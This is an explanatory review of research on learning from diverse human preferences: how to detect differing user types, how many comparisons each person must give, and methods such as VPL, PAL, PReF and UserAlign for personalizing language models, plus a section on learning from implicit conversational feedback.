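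It also matters whether people with no preference click at random. Suppose 40 percent of people have no preference and always click on whichever answer comes first, while the rest split evenly. The first answer then wins 70 percent of the time, although people with a preference are evenly divided. If developers don't know how people with no preference click, they can't even tell from forced choices which answer people prefer on average. A skip button fixes this, but a single button still merges people who find the answers equally good with people who find them impossible to compare. With separate buttons, developers could count each group.

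Reliable estimates also take a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues propose setting a cut-off for each number, then asking for more information if α is high, personalizing if only τ is high, and otherwise treating disagreement as noise. Suppose the true values of τ and α for one pair of answers are both at least 0.2 from their cut-offs. To guarantee the right decision with 95 percent probability, one would need about 3,800 people answering twice, 15,300 anonymous choices and 240 responses with a skip option, according to their formulas. These are cautious bounds, and much smaller samples worked in their simulations, which used 512 anonymous choices and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds of response. With anonymous choices alone, the rule did little better than guessing. All the simulations used synthetic data generated from the same constructions as the proofs, so they confirm the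 mathematics but don't show how real annotators behave when asked the same question again.

### Offering a third answer

Developers may be unable to ask the same person for more than one choice. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that they can still learn the mix of preferences in a population if each person chooses among three answers instead of two.

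They assume that each answer has known features, such as how detailed or how formal it is, and that a person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

The weights w differ between people, and the goal is to recover their distribution in the population. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, extended to three answers, so a person picks each answer with probability proportional to e raised to its reward.

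The proof that two-way choices fail takes one line. Let half the population have weights w and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, −w. If d is the difference in features between two answers, the first answer wins with probability

½ σ(w · d) + ½ σ(−w · d) = ½

because the two logistic terms always add up to 1. Every pair of answers splits 50-50, whatever w is. Strong opposing tastes, weak opposing tastes and no tastes at all therefore produce identical data, even with infinitely many users and every possible pair. The cancellation also occurs inside larger populations, so any mirror-image groups stay hidden while everyone else's choices look informative.

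With three answers, the cancellation breaks down. Suppose that restaurant lists differ only in spiciness, scored +1 for fiery, 0 for medium and −1 for mild:

| Weight on spiciness | Fiery against mild | Fiery, medium and mild together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 50% / 50% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| +1 for half, −1 for half | 50% / 50% | 38% / 24% / 38% |
| +2 for half, −2 for half | 50% / 50% | 44% / 12% / 44% |

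People choose the medium list less often as their tastes become stronger, because each group prefers an option at one end. People with weights of +2 and −2 both pick it 12 percent of the time, so the drop remains when their choices are averaged. When the answers differ only slightly, the shares in a three-way choice depend on the average squared weight, which measures how far tastes spread out, but in a two-way choice that term is exactly zero. Finer effects of the same kind give the higher moments of the distribution, and the moments together determine its shape.

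For the full result, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem that the economists Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved in 2012 for models of consumer choice. The theorem requires that the distribution of weights not have extremely heavy tails, a condition that normal, uniform and exponential distributions all meet. The answers must vary in every feature, since nobody could learn about a taste for spice from lists that were all equally spicy. People's weights must also be independent of the answers they see. This assumption is reasonable when a company assigns prompts to annotators at random, but less so when users write their own. For example, students who need financial aid will ask about it more often, so the answers they compare will differ from other students' answers.

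The theorem also does not specify how much data a good estimate requires. *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2020) shows that, in the same choice model, some basic facts about the distribution of weights are only irregularly identifiable, such as the share of people whose weight falls below a given value. Estimates of these facts improve more slowly than usual as data accumulate, unless researchers assume more about the distribution's shape. One common assumption is that there are only a few types of user, though Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum.

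The researchers tested the idea on three simulated personalities choosing among short phrases such as "act wild and crazy", using personality trait scores from an existing dataset. Two of the personalities had exactly opposite weights on the same traits, and each made up 30 percent of users. The third had weights on different traits and made up the other 40 percent. Every simulated user made one choice, between either two or three phrases. The researchers then used EM-DPO, which sorts users into types while it trains a model for each type. The table shows how accurately the best-matching model predicted each personality's choices.

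| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Inferred types, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Inferred types, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known, large dataset | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved accuracy for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but it remained far below what the models achieved with known types. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to identifiability, because picking one phrase out of three gives more information than picking one out of two. The experiment modestly supports the theorem, but real people may not compare three long answers as consistently as the simulated users compared phrases.

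It is possible to know the mix of types in a population without knowing each person's type. In the restaurant example with weights of +2 and −2, someone who picks the fiery list almost certainly belongs to the group that likes spice, but someone who picks the medium list is equally likely to belong to either group.

### How many answers each person must give

More answers from each person can make up for a less informative question, but below certain numbers of answers per person, adding people doesn't help. The clearest example comes from the ideal point model, which treats items as points in a space with d dimensions. For restaurants, these might include spiciness, price and noise. Each diner has an ideal restaurant in this space and prefers whichever of two options is closer to it. Diners have different ideals but measure distance the same way, so they agree on how large a difference in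 price matters as much as one step in spiciness.

In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) worked out how many comparisons it takes to learn the shared measure and everyone's ideal points together. With d dimensions, the measure has d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers and each ideal point has d. For 10 dimensions, the measure has 55 and each diner's ideal point has 10, so a single diner would have to answer at least 65 questions. If 55 diners share the work, 11 questions each can be enough, as long as the researchers choose the pairs well.

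Ten questions per diner would not be enough, even with infinitely many diners. In *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove that if nobody answers more than d questions, it is generally impossible to learn anything about the shared measure, because any measure can fit the answers perfectly if the ideal points shift to match. Each new diner adds ten answers but also ten unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal point, which leaves no information about the shared measure. This holds even if diners report exactly how much closer one restaurant is to their ideal than the other, which is far more information than a click provides.

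The result applies to almost any set of items, but real items often have helpful structure. For example, restaurants of one cuisine might differ in only two or three ways. Wang and colleagues show that when items form groups like this, developers can learn the measure within each group from a few comparisons per person, and combine the pieces into the full measure if the groups cover enough of the space. Without such structure, the threshold is a serious obstacle, because modern AI models' numerical representations can have thousands of dimensions.

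This result is compatible with the finding that one three-way choice per person is enough, because the two rest on different assumptions. Wang and colleagues let each person's ideal point be anything, with no assumption about how people's ideals relate to the items they see. The three-way theorem assumes that everyone comes from one population and that their preferences are independent of the answers they see. Under these assumptions, one person's choice is evidence about others, but the theorem's guarantee depends on how well the sampling meets them.

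Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, asked how many times each user must compare the same two AI models on the same task before a developer can rank the models by average utility. One comparison per user is not enough. Let p be a user's chance of preferring the first model. With k comparisons per user, the data reveal only the first k moments of p across users. One comparison gives the average of p, and two also give its variance, which is the persistent disagreement from the earlier rule on a different scale.

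Two different populations can share several moments. Suppose one consists of two mildly opposed halves, one preferring the first model 30 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. In the second population, three-quarters of users choose each model half the time, and the rest are split equally between strong preferences, choosing the first model either 10 or 90 percent of the time. The first three moments are identical, so asking each user three times can't distinguish the populations. Asking four times can, but it is difficult because 24.8 percent of users would give the same answer every time in the first population and 25.8 percent would in the second.

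Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed to rank models by average utility grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. Each time the gap shrinks tenfold, the number needed rises by roughly the same amount. A simple method that estimates each user's utilities separately and averages them needs at least about a hundred times as many repeats when the gap shrinks tenfold, because estimates from a few answers are biased and averaging over more users doesn't remove the bias.

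A randomized method further reduces the average number of comparisons. It stops after a random number of repeats for each user and gives extra weight to the rare long runs to compensate for the runs it cut short. The maximum number of repeats still grows logarithmically, but the average stays constant. In simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, the method used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task on average. The guarantee depends on users following the Bradley-Terry model with a known level of reliability, and on repeats being independent.

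Existing data often fall short of even these small numbers. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Votes on different prompts also don't count as repeats of the same comparison.

### What to collect, and what it costs

A developer who wants to detect user types should first record which judgments came from the same person. A random code in place of a name is enough. This takes no extra work from annotators, but it creates a privacy risk because a person's linked answers about health or politics can form a revealing profile. Wang and colleagues list privacy, mental effort and expense as reasons people may not want to answer many questions.

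Each repeated question takes time that an annotator could have spent on a new prompt. Saravanan and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of questions and using ordinary anonymous choices for the rest. Spacing out the repeats would make people less likely to remember their first answers, but it would require keeping the same annotators for longer.

A skip button is easy to build. It yields fewer judgments with a winner, though the lost judgments would often have been random clicks. The greater risk is that annotators use it to avoid difficult comparisons, which would make the non-binary share look higher than it is. Developers could check for this by asking annotators why they skipped, though this adds another question.

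Offering three answers gives annotators more to read for each judgment, which is a burden if each answer is a page long. They only need to pick their favorite, not rank all three, but the training method has to use the three-way formula. If developers split each choice into two wins for the favorite and treat them as unrelated pairs, they lose the information that made the third answer useful.

Developers can combine these measures, and the best mix depends on what they want to know. For the college chatbot, asking some students the same question twice would be an easy way to check whether lasting differences exist. The codes should come first, however, because developers can add repeats, skip buttons and third answers in a later round but can't restore discarded links between judgments.

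## How do systems infer one person's preferences from a few choices?

Most methods compare a person's choices with other people's to work out whom the person resembles. The simplest version uses Bayes' rule and a short list of user types. Suppose type A users pick the shorter of two answers 90 percent of the time, and type B users pick it 30 percent of the time. If the types are equally common and the system knows nothing else about a new user, it starts at 50 percent for each. If the user then picks two short answers and a long one, the probability that they are type A rises to about 56 percent.

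| Choices so far | Chance of these choices from type A | Chance from type B | Probability that the user is type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Short | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Short, short | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Short, short, long | 0.081 | 0.063 | 56% |

The final probability that the user is type A is 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.063), or 56 percent. One long answer offsets most of the earlier evidence because type B users pick long answers seven times as often as type A users do. The system's predicted probability that the next pick will be short is now 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.3, or about 64 percent.

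The estimate also depends on the population prior. If only 20 percent of users were type A, the same three choices would leave the probability of type A at 24 percent. A type A user would then have to pick two short answers in a row, instead of the one needed with equal priors, before the system rated type A as more likely.

This example assumes that the types and their habits are already known, but in practice the system has to learn both from people nobody has sorted into types.

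### Learning the types along with the models

Chidambaram and colleagues used EM-DPO in their experiments with three-way choices. The method alternates between estimating each annotator's type and training a language model for each type. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a much older statistical method for data with missing labels.

The assignment step is the calculation above. For annotator i and type k, it gives

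γ(i, k) = η(k) × Π P(choice | type k) / Σ η(l) × Π P(choice | type l)

where η(k) is the estimated share of annotators who belong to type k, each product runs over the annotator's choices, and the sum runs over all types l. In the example, each η is 0.5 and the two products are 0.081 and 0.063. EM-DPO gets the probabilities of the choices from the language models themselves. If type k's model has raised the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one, the choice counts as likely for type k.

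The training step first resets each η(k) to the average of γ(i, k) across annotators. It then trains each type's model with DPO on everyone's comparisons, weighted by γ. The user in the example would count 56 percent toward type A's model and 44 percent toward type B's. The updated models give new assignments, and the two steps repeat.

Chidambaram and colleagues begin with a rough clustering of the annotators, because the procedure could not tell the types apart if the models started out identical and every annotator had the same weights. They warn that the result depends on this starting point and that the procedure can settle on a poor solution. Developers also have to choose the number of types.

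One test used polling data from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 training users, who each answered 32 questions. Without using data on users' countries, EM-DPO trained a set of models that predicted choices with 71 to 77 percent accuracy, compared with 68 to 75 percent for a single DPO model. EM-DPO did better for Britain and Pakistan but slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico, and its average lead was about half a percentage point. The test scored each country using the trained model that suited it best, so it doesn't show how many answers the system would need from a new user to pick the right model.

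A 56 percent probability of type A means the system is unsure which type the user is, not that the user's tastes lie between the two. After enough answers, the system will usually become nearly certain of one type, even if the user fits neither well. Other designs therefore let users fall between types.

### Describing a user with a latent vector

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaced the list of types with a continuous space. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), describes each user with a latent vector z, a list of numbers that stands in for the hidden context. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. The method has four parts:

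1. A pretrained language model converts each prompt and answer into a numerical representation.
2. An encoder takes several of the user's comparisons in this form and produces a normal distribution over z, which can be wide if the comparisons leave a lot of doubt.
3. A reward model takes a new answer and a value of z drawn from that distribution, and returns a score r(answer, z). The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to this user's scores.
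4. The policy also receives z, so one network can behave differently for different users.

Training the encoder and reward model maximizes

average log P(choice | z) − KL( q(z | comparisons), p(z) )

The first term is higher when z helps predict the user's choices. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for the user, p(z) is a prior shared by all users, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. This penalty keeps a user's description close to the population's unless their choices justify moving it. VPL therefore assumes that a few comparisons are enough to locate a user in the space. The only data it needs beyond what standard RLHF uses is a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

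Comparisons reveal differences between scores, and Poddar and colleagues found that the size of those differences can vary a lot with z, the variable that represents the user. This makes it hard to train one policy for everyone, so they replaced the raw score with the average probability that this user would prefer the answer to other answers in the data. The new score amounts to a Borda count for one person, so it avoids the problems of pooling people with different needs.

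In the language tests, simulated users each answered two to eight questions from a fixed survey set. One dataset had two types of user, one judging responses by helpfulness and the other by honesty, and the researchers removed the comparisons on which the two types agreed. A standard reward model could therefore do little better than guess. Using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it scored 50 percent, while VPL scored 75 percent. With four types of user, the standard model scored 53 percent and VPL scored 61 percent. The language results apply only to reward models, because Poddar and colleagues trained policies only in simulated control tasks, such as steering a robot to a user's preferred location.

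Later results for VPL are less encouraging. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested it on two newer small language models. VPL scored about 50 percent on the dataset with two types, compared with 75 percent in the original paper, and 58 to 59 percent on the dataset with four types. One possible cause is posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly everyone the same distribution and the reward model learns to ignore z. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a known problem for VPL when each user gives little feedback.

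### Placing users among prototypes

PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, restricts where a user can be. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from the ideal point model of diners and restaurants. On its own, that model requires each diner to answer enough questions to fix every coordinate of their ideal. PAL assumes instead that every user's ideal is a weighted average of K prototypes:

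ideal point = w₁ × prototype 1 + … + w_K × prototype K

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If one prototype likes a spiciness of 2, another likes 10, and a diner's weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the diner's ideal is 8. This diner would choose a restaurant with a spiciness of 7 over one with 10, because 7 is closer to 8. A neural network learns the space in which to measure these distances. In a second version of PAL, the ideal also depends on the prompt, so the model can represent a user who wants brevity in one context and detail in another.

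During training, the model learns the space and the prototypes from everyone's comparisons, so a new user only needs to supply enough information to set K weights. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear version, that the number of comparisons needed from each user grows roughly with K rather than with the number of dimensions, if enough other users have already contributed. A user who has answered nothing can start with the average of all previous users' weights, which is another population prior.

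The most impressive result comes from pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, in a version of the dataset where preferences depended only on length. The majority always preferred the longer summary and the minority always preferred the shorter one, so two prototypes covered everyone. With 10 comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 92 percent of their other choices, compared with 55 percent for ordinary DPO. With 20, it predicted new users' choices as well as those of users in the training data.

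On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, PAL scored 70.5 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for the best previous model. Chen and colleagues report that PAL could beat earlier models even with a single prototype, which allows no personalization. They suspect that many datasets contain little disagreement because annotators follow strict instructions. When they altered the images so that one group of simulated users preferred red tones and another preferred blue, PAL scored 95 percent, compared with 75 percent for a standard reward model.

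PAL's weights are specific to each person, so it can't personalize for someone who hasn't made any comparisons. To test PAL on such users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had to replace the weights with a network that predicts them.

### Giving each user weights on shared features

Reward factorization scores answers with a weighted sum of features, as Chidambaram and colleagues did in their proof about three-way choices, but it learns the features from data. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF:

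r(answer) = λ₁ × φ₁(answer) + … + λ_J × φ_J(answer)

The functions φ are the same for everyone, and the weights λ differ from user to user. Suppose the features are detail and formality, and a user's weights are 2 and −1. An answer that scores 1 on both features gets a reward of 1. A less detailed, informal answer that scores 0.5 on detail and −0.5 on formality gets a reward of 1.5. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the user will pick the informal answer 62 percent of the time.

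To learn the features, PReF arranges past choices in a grid with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. If tastes depend on only a few features, a few underlying patterns should account for most of the grid. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding such patterns, gives a first estimate of the features and weights. Training then adjusts both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because doubling every feature and halving every weight would leave all predictions unchanged, PReF also penalizes large weights to keep the process stable.

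For a new user, PReF keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which needs little data and has no local optima that are worse than the best solution. The language model doesn't need retraining. For example, it can write several answers, and the system can return the one that scores highest for this user.

Most of the tests used simulated people. In one dataset, a language model played 84 users, each with two traits from a list of seven opposing pairs, such as preferring long or short answers. The other dataset was PRISM, a collection of conversations in which about 1,500 people from around the world rated chatbot answers. PReF's grid requires different people to judge the same answers, but hardly any of the people in PRISM had done so, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models add simulated judgments.

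PReF beat a standard reward model after five answers from each new user. The paper also says PReF needs up to 30 times fewer answers from a user than standard RLHF. In the closest experiment the text describes, it needed 25 times fewer answers than a separate reward model trained only on each user's answers. Ordinary RLHF needs no answers from a new user, so the figure measures how much PReF gains by using other users' answers, not how much it improves on the usual chatbot.

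Another test on PRISM compared learning from people's choices with using instructions they had written for a chatbot. Answers that followed the instructions beat unpersonalized ones 62 percent of the time, while PReF's answers did so 77 percent of the time after five comparisons and 80 percent after ten. A language model judged the answers, so the participants themselves might not agree.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran one study with real people, in which PReF estimated each of 28 volunteers' weights from 15 choices. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 57 to 77). This is a good result for features learned entirely from simulated users. However, the volunteers didn't compare their own personalized answers with those for somebody else, so a change that pleased nearly everyone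 would also have counted as a success.

### Choosing informative questions

Some questions reveal much more than others. If type A and type B users both pick the short answer 60 percent of the time on some topic, asking about it leaves the probability of type A at 50 percent. With the question in the opening example, where the rates are 90 and 30 percent, the system would guess the type correctly 80 percent of the time after one answer. If the rates were 90 and 10 percent, it would guess correctly 90 percent of the time.

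PReF looks for questions on which plausible versions of the user disagree. Let λ̂ be the current estimate of the user's weights and Δφ the difference in features between two answers. The uncertainty about that pair is

U = max | λ · Δφ − λ̂ · Δφ |

where the maximum covers all the weights that the user's answers so far leave plausible. If the system is sure that the user likes detail but can't tell whether they like formality, it should show them two answers that are equally detailed and differ in formality. PReF can have the language model write such a pair. In a simulated test, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. VPL can also choose questions, by looking for those whose answers would tell it most about z. In simulated control tasks, this halved the number needed.

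Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, dispensed with data from other users. Their method, UserAlign, personalizes the answer to a single request, such as what to cook for dinner. A language model first writes 20 candidate answers, and an off-the-shelf model converts each into 64 numbers that serve as its features. UserAlign then repeats these steps:

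1. It estimates the user's weights and finds the candidate that scores highest.
2. It searches the weights that are still plausible for the case in which some rival would beat that candidate by the most.
3. It asks the user to choose between the two, and rules out all weights that contradict the choice.
4. It stops when no rival could be much better under any remaining weights.

UserAlign rules out weights completely, whereas Bayes' rule would only make them less likely. Pădurean and colleagues justify this by arguing that people have clear and stable preferences during a short task. Ruling out weights speeds up learning considerably, but one careless click can eliminate the user's true preferences. If the answers contradict one another so badly that no weights remain, UserAlign goes back to its best single estimate.

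The researchers tested it with 960 people recruited online. Some played a character and others followed their own tastes. The table shows the share of the second group who preferred the selected answer to the language model's default.

| Task | Comparisons | Random questions | UserAlign's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | 5 | 73% | 79% |
| Food advice | 10 | 77% | 86% |
| Generated images | 10 | 78% | 80% |
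| Generated images | 20 | 79% | 82% |

A candidate picked at random beat the default only 42 to 44 percent of the time, so asking people any questions helped a great deal. Choosing the questions well added less, and the differences for images are small enough to be due to chance. UserAlign did better when people played a character, beating random questions by 8 to 11 points after the full set of comparisons. Characters probably have simpler tastes than real people, which is a reason to be careful with results from simulated users.

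UserAlign also starts from nothing with each request. Ten comparisons may be reasonable before someone commissions an illustration, but few people would make ten to get one idea for dinner. Answering PReF's questions takes similar effort, but PReF can reuse the weights afterward.

### How the methods compare

In Shenfeld and colleagues' own comparison on the 84 simulated users, PReF scored 77, 83 and 85 after 5, 10 and 20 answers. VPL scored 78, 80 and 80, and PAL scored 56, 59 and 61. (According to the text, these are AUC-ROC scores, on which guessing gets 50, but the table's caption labels them win rates.) VPL did at least as well as PReF after 5 answers but stopped improving after 10.

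Two comparisons from 2026 include more methods and some real users. Lee and colleagues gave every method the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and included LoRe, a 2025 method closely related to PReF. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) explains that LoRe learns one set of reward directions for all users, who differ only in how much weight they give each direction.

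Lee and colleagues' own method, variational reward factorization (VRF), combines shared reward functions with VPL's idea of representing a user as a distribution. VRF estimates the user's position from each comparison, along with a standard deviation, and then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For example, if one comparison gives an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and another gives 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the combined estimate is 0.6. Each shared reward function also has a distribution in the same space, and VRF gives more weight to the functions whose distributions are closest to the user's.

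The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data.

| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated users) | Reddit summaries (real users) | PRISM (real users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

The older methods hardly improved on a standard reward model, and often did worse. PAL scored 61 percent on Reddit summaries, far below the 92 percent in its original paper, which used preferences based on length instead of the labelers' own choices. On PersonalLLM, which simulates users by combining existing reward models in different proportions, PReF predicted 94 percent of choices for users in its training data but 81 percent for new users, so a good deal of what it learned about the first group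 didn't transfer.

VRF did best throughout, but its lead over the standard model on PRISM was only 1.4 points. It also estimates a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has processed their comparisons, whereas PAL, LoRe and PReF take about 100 milliseconds because they run an optimization for each user.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements each user's few answers with responses that nobody has judged. The method first learns from the user's real comparisons, then predicts whether that user would like each response in a large shared pool. It keeps the high-confidence predictions and trains on them as if they were real judgments.

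This needs an extra step, because comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores. A model might score two answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and two answers to another prompt 1 and 0. It would rank both pairs correctly, but the rejected answer to the first prompt would score far higher than the preferred answer to the second. PerSPL therefore pushes the average score of each pair toward zero, so the scores in both pairs move toward 0.5 and −0.5.

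Xu and colleagues compared it with several methods, including one from *One Adapts to Any* (2026) called meta reward modeling, which learns a starting point from which a reward model can adapt quickly to a new person. These are the results for new users:

| Method | HelpSteer2 (simulated users) | Reddit summaries (real users) | Chatbot Arena (real users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 63.2% | 64.3% | 78.1% |
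| LoRe | 70.1% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| Meta reward modeling | 70.9% | 69.8% | 77.2% |
| PerSPL | 71.2% | 70.1% | 81.0% |

On Chatbot Arena, each new user supplied 12 comparisons. With these, LoRe gained 0.3 points and meta reward modeling lost 0.9, both smaller than the roughly 2-point variation between runs. PerSPL gained 2.9. VPL and PAL scored much lower than the standard model on all three datasets, but that comparison isn't fair because Xu and colleagues ran them on the older, smaller language models they were originally written for.

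The two sets of results also disagree. On PersonalLLM, LoRe beat the standard model by 5 points in Xu and colleagues' tests but lost to it by 2 points in Lee and colleagues' tests, even with the same setting for how much users differ. Xu and colleagues used fixed features from a strong pretrained reward model, while Lee and colleagues retrained a small language model. Each team also found its own method best. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) calls the evidence for personalization mixed, citing other work in which unpersonalized models often matched or beat personalized ones.

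Without repeated questions, it is hard to tell how much the methods could still improve. A score of 62 percent on PRISM could mean that they miss most of what makes people different, or that much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

### When a new user differs in a new way

Most of these methods save effort by assuming that new users vary in the same ways as earlier ones. Suppose a restaurant recommender has learned from people who all love spicy food but disagree about noise. It has a feature for differences in how much users like quiet, but none for differences in how much they like spice. The Mumbai traveler, who avoids spicy food, then chooses between ten pairs of restaurants and picks the one with milder food every time. If that restaurant is also the quieter one in eight of the ten pairs, the system will infer that the traveler likes quiet places. It may then recommend a quiet restaurant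 that serves spicy food.

More answers of the same kind would only make the system more certain of its mistake. Choosing questions carefully wouldn't help either, because two restaurants that differ only in spice have identical features in the model. Δφ and the uncertainty U are then both zero, so the system would assign no value to the one question that would reveal the problem. Developers might not notice it from the model's score either, since predicting eight choices out of ten correctly is a good result by the standards of the tests above.

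The problem differs by design. A system with a fixed list of types will soon classify a user who always picks long answers as type B with near certainty, even though type B users pick short ones 30 percent of the time. PAL can't represent anyone whose ideal lies outside the range of its prototypes. If the prototypes' ideal spiciness levels are 2 and 10, no set of weights gives an ideal of 0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of users arrive. VPL's encoder can produce some z for any set of comparisons, but it has no training examples showing what an unfamiliar pattern means. UserAlign doesn't depend on earlier users, but it can only learn about differences that its off-the-shelf features capture and its candidate answers contain.

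Kang gives a condition under which shared features are good enough. He assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features, as in PReF, and measures regret, the reward users lose when the system doesn't give them their best answer. If users' weights vary in every direction that could change somebody's best answer, a simple learning method keeps total regret below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Otherwise, total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of time for every method in a broad class. The theorem covers a fixed set of users who all contribute data. A newcomer with an unusual preference is worse off, because the features were chosen before they arrived.

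The usual benchmarks barely test whether a method works for new users whose preferences differ in kind from those in training. Simulated new users are typically generated the same way as the training users. In PAL's test on Reddit summaries, every new user preferred either longer or shorter summaries, as the training users had. PReF's simulated users all had traits drawn from the same seven pairs. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) used a harder test in two simulated control tasks, where some new users wanted kinds of behavior that had been left out of training. With 30 comparisons from each new user, its methods predicted their preferences better than VPL did, including one method trained without data on which annotator made each comparison. That is several times as many comparisons per user as in VPL's language tests, and these users were also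 simulated.

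## Can a system learn from reactions that were never meant as feedback?

Yes, but the reactions explain only part of the improvement researchers report. Developers want to use them because deliberate feedback is hard to get. Methods for inferring one person's preferences often need five to thirty choices from each new user, and most users never rate an answer. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) puts the share who do at 1 to 3 percent, citing a software vendor's guide. But everyone does something after reading an answer, even if they only close the window.

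Researchers have looked for evidence in what people type, how they edit drafts and how they move the mouse. Every such signal has more than one possible explanation:

| Reaction | Common explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | The answer was good | The answer was flattering |
| Rephrasing the request | The answer missed the point | The user thought of a better question |
| Correction | The answer was wrong | The user is wrong |
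| Request for clarification | Something was missing | The answer made the user curious |
| Editing a draft | The wording was poor | The user knows something about the reader that the model doesn't |
| Moving the cursor far down the text | The user was interested | The user was searching for the useful part |
| Silence | The user was satisfied | The user gave up |

### From a complaint to a training example

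Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give a simple example. A user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer with YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The user hasn't rated anything, but a developer can turn the objection into a pairwise comparison:

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
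|---|---|---|
| Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet? | YES | YES, water is wet. |

In this approach, a language model reads the user's objection and writes the preferred answer. DPO can then train on this answer and the original as if the user had chosen between them, although the user saw only the original.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method doesn't need a rewritten answer. It runs the model over its original answer twice, with and without the user's objection in the prompt, and compares the probabilities of each token (a word or piece of a word):

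signal = log(probability with the objection / probability without it)

Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 without the objection and 0.06 with it. The signal is −2.3, so training makes the comma less likely in replies to similar prompts. If the user had changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would be almost equal and the model would barely change.

### What real conversations contain

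Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who received free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models. The researchers read 109 conversations and labeled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing, requests for clarification, complaints that explain how to fix the answer, and complaints that don't.

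More than half of the later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. In the WildChat sample, feedback appeared in 30 of 34 second messages and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. In the LMSYS sample, it appeared in 43 of 74 second messages and in 24 of 25 from the fifth onward.

These rates are far higher than the 3.89 percent of ChatGPT conversations that Sharma and colleagues cited, partly because Liu and colleagues read conversations that were more likely to contain feedback. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset already known to contain it. The WildChat ones averaged about six user messages, whereas *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.54 turns for WildChat as a whole. People who are satisfied with the first answer often stop there, so long conversations contain more complaints. The definition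 of negative feedback also raises the rates, because it includes requests for more detail even if the user liked the answer.

Nobody can label a million conversations by hand, so Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, could detect feedback. On the 109 conversations, it chose the correct label out of six 49 percent of the time. When it only had to decide whether a message contained feedback, it found 36 percent of the messages that did, and 61 percent of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. On short excerpts chosen because they contained feedback, it found 69 percent of it. Newer models may be more accurate, but people also disagree about these labels. Two of the researchers labeled about half the conversations independently, and their agreement on the six labels was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

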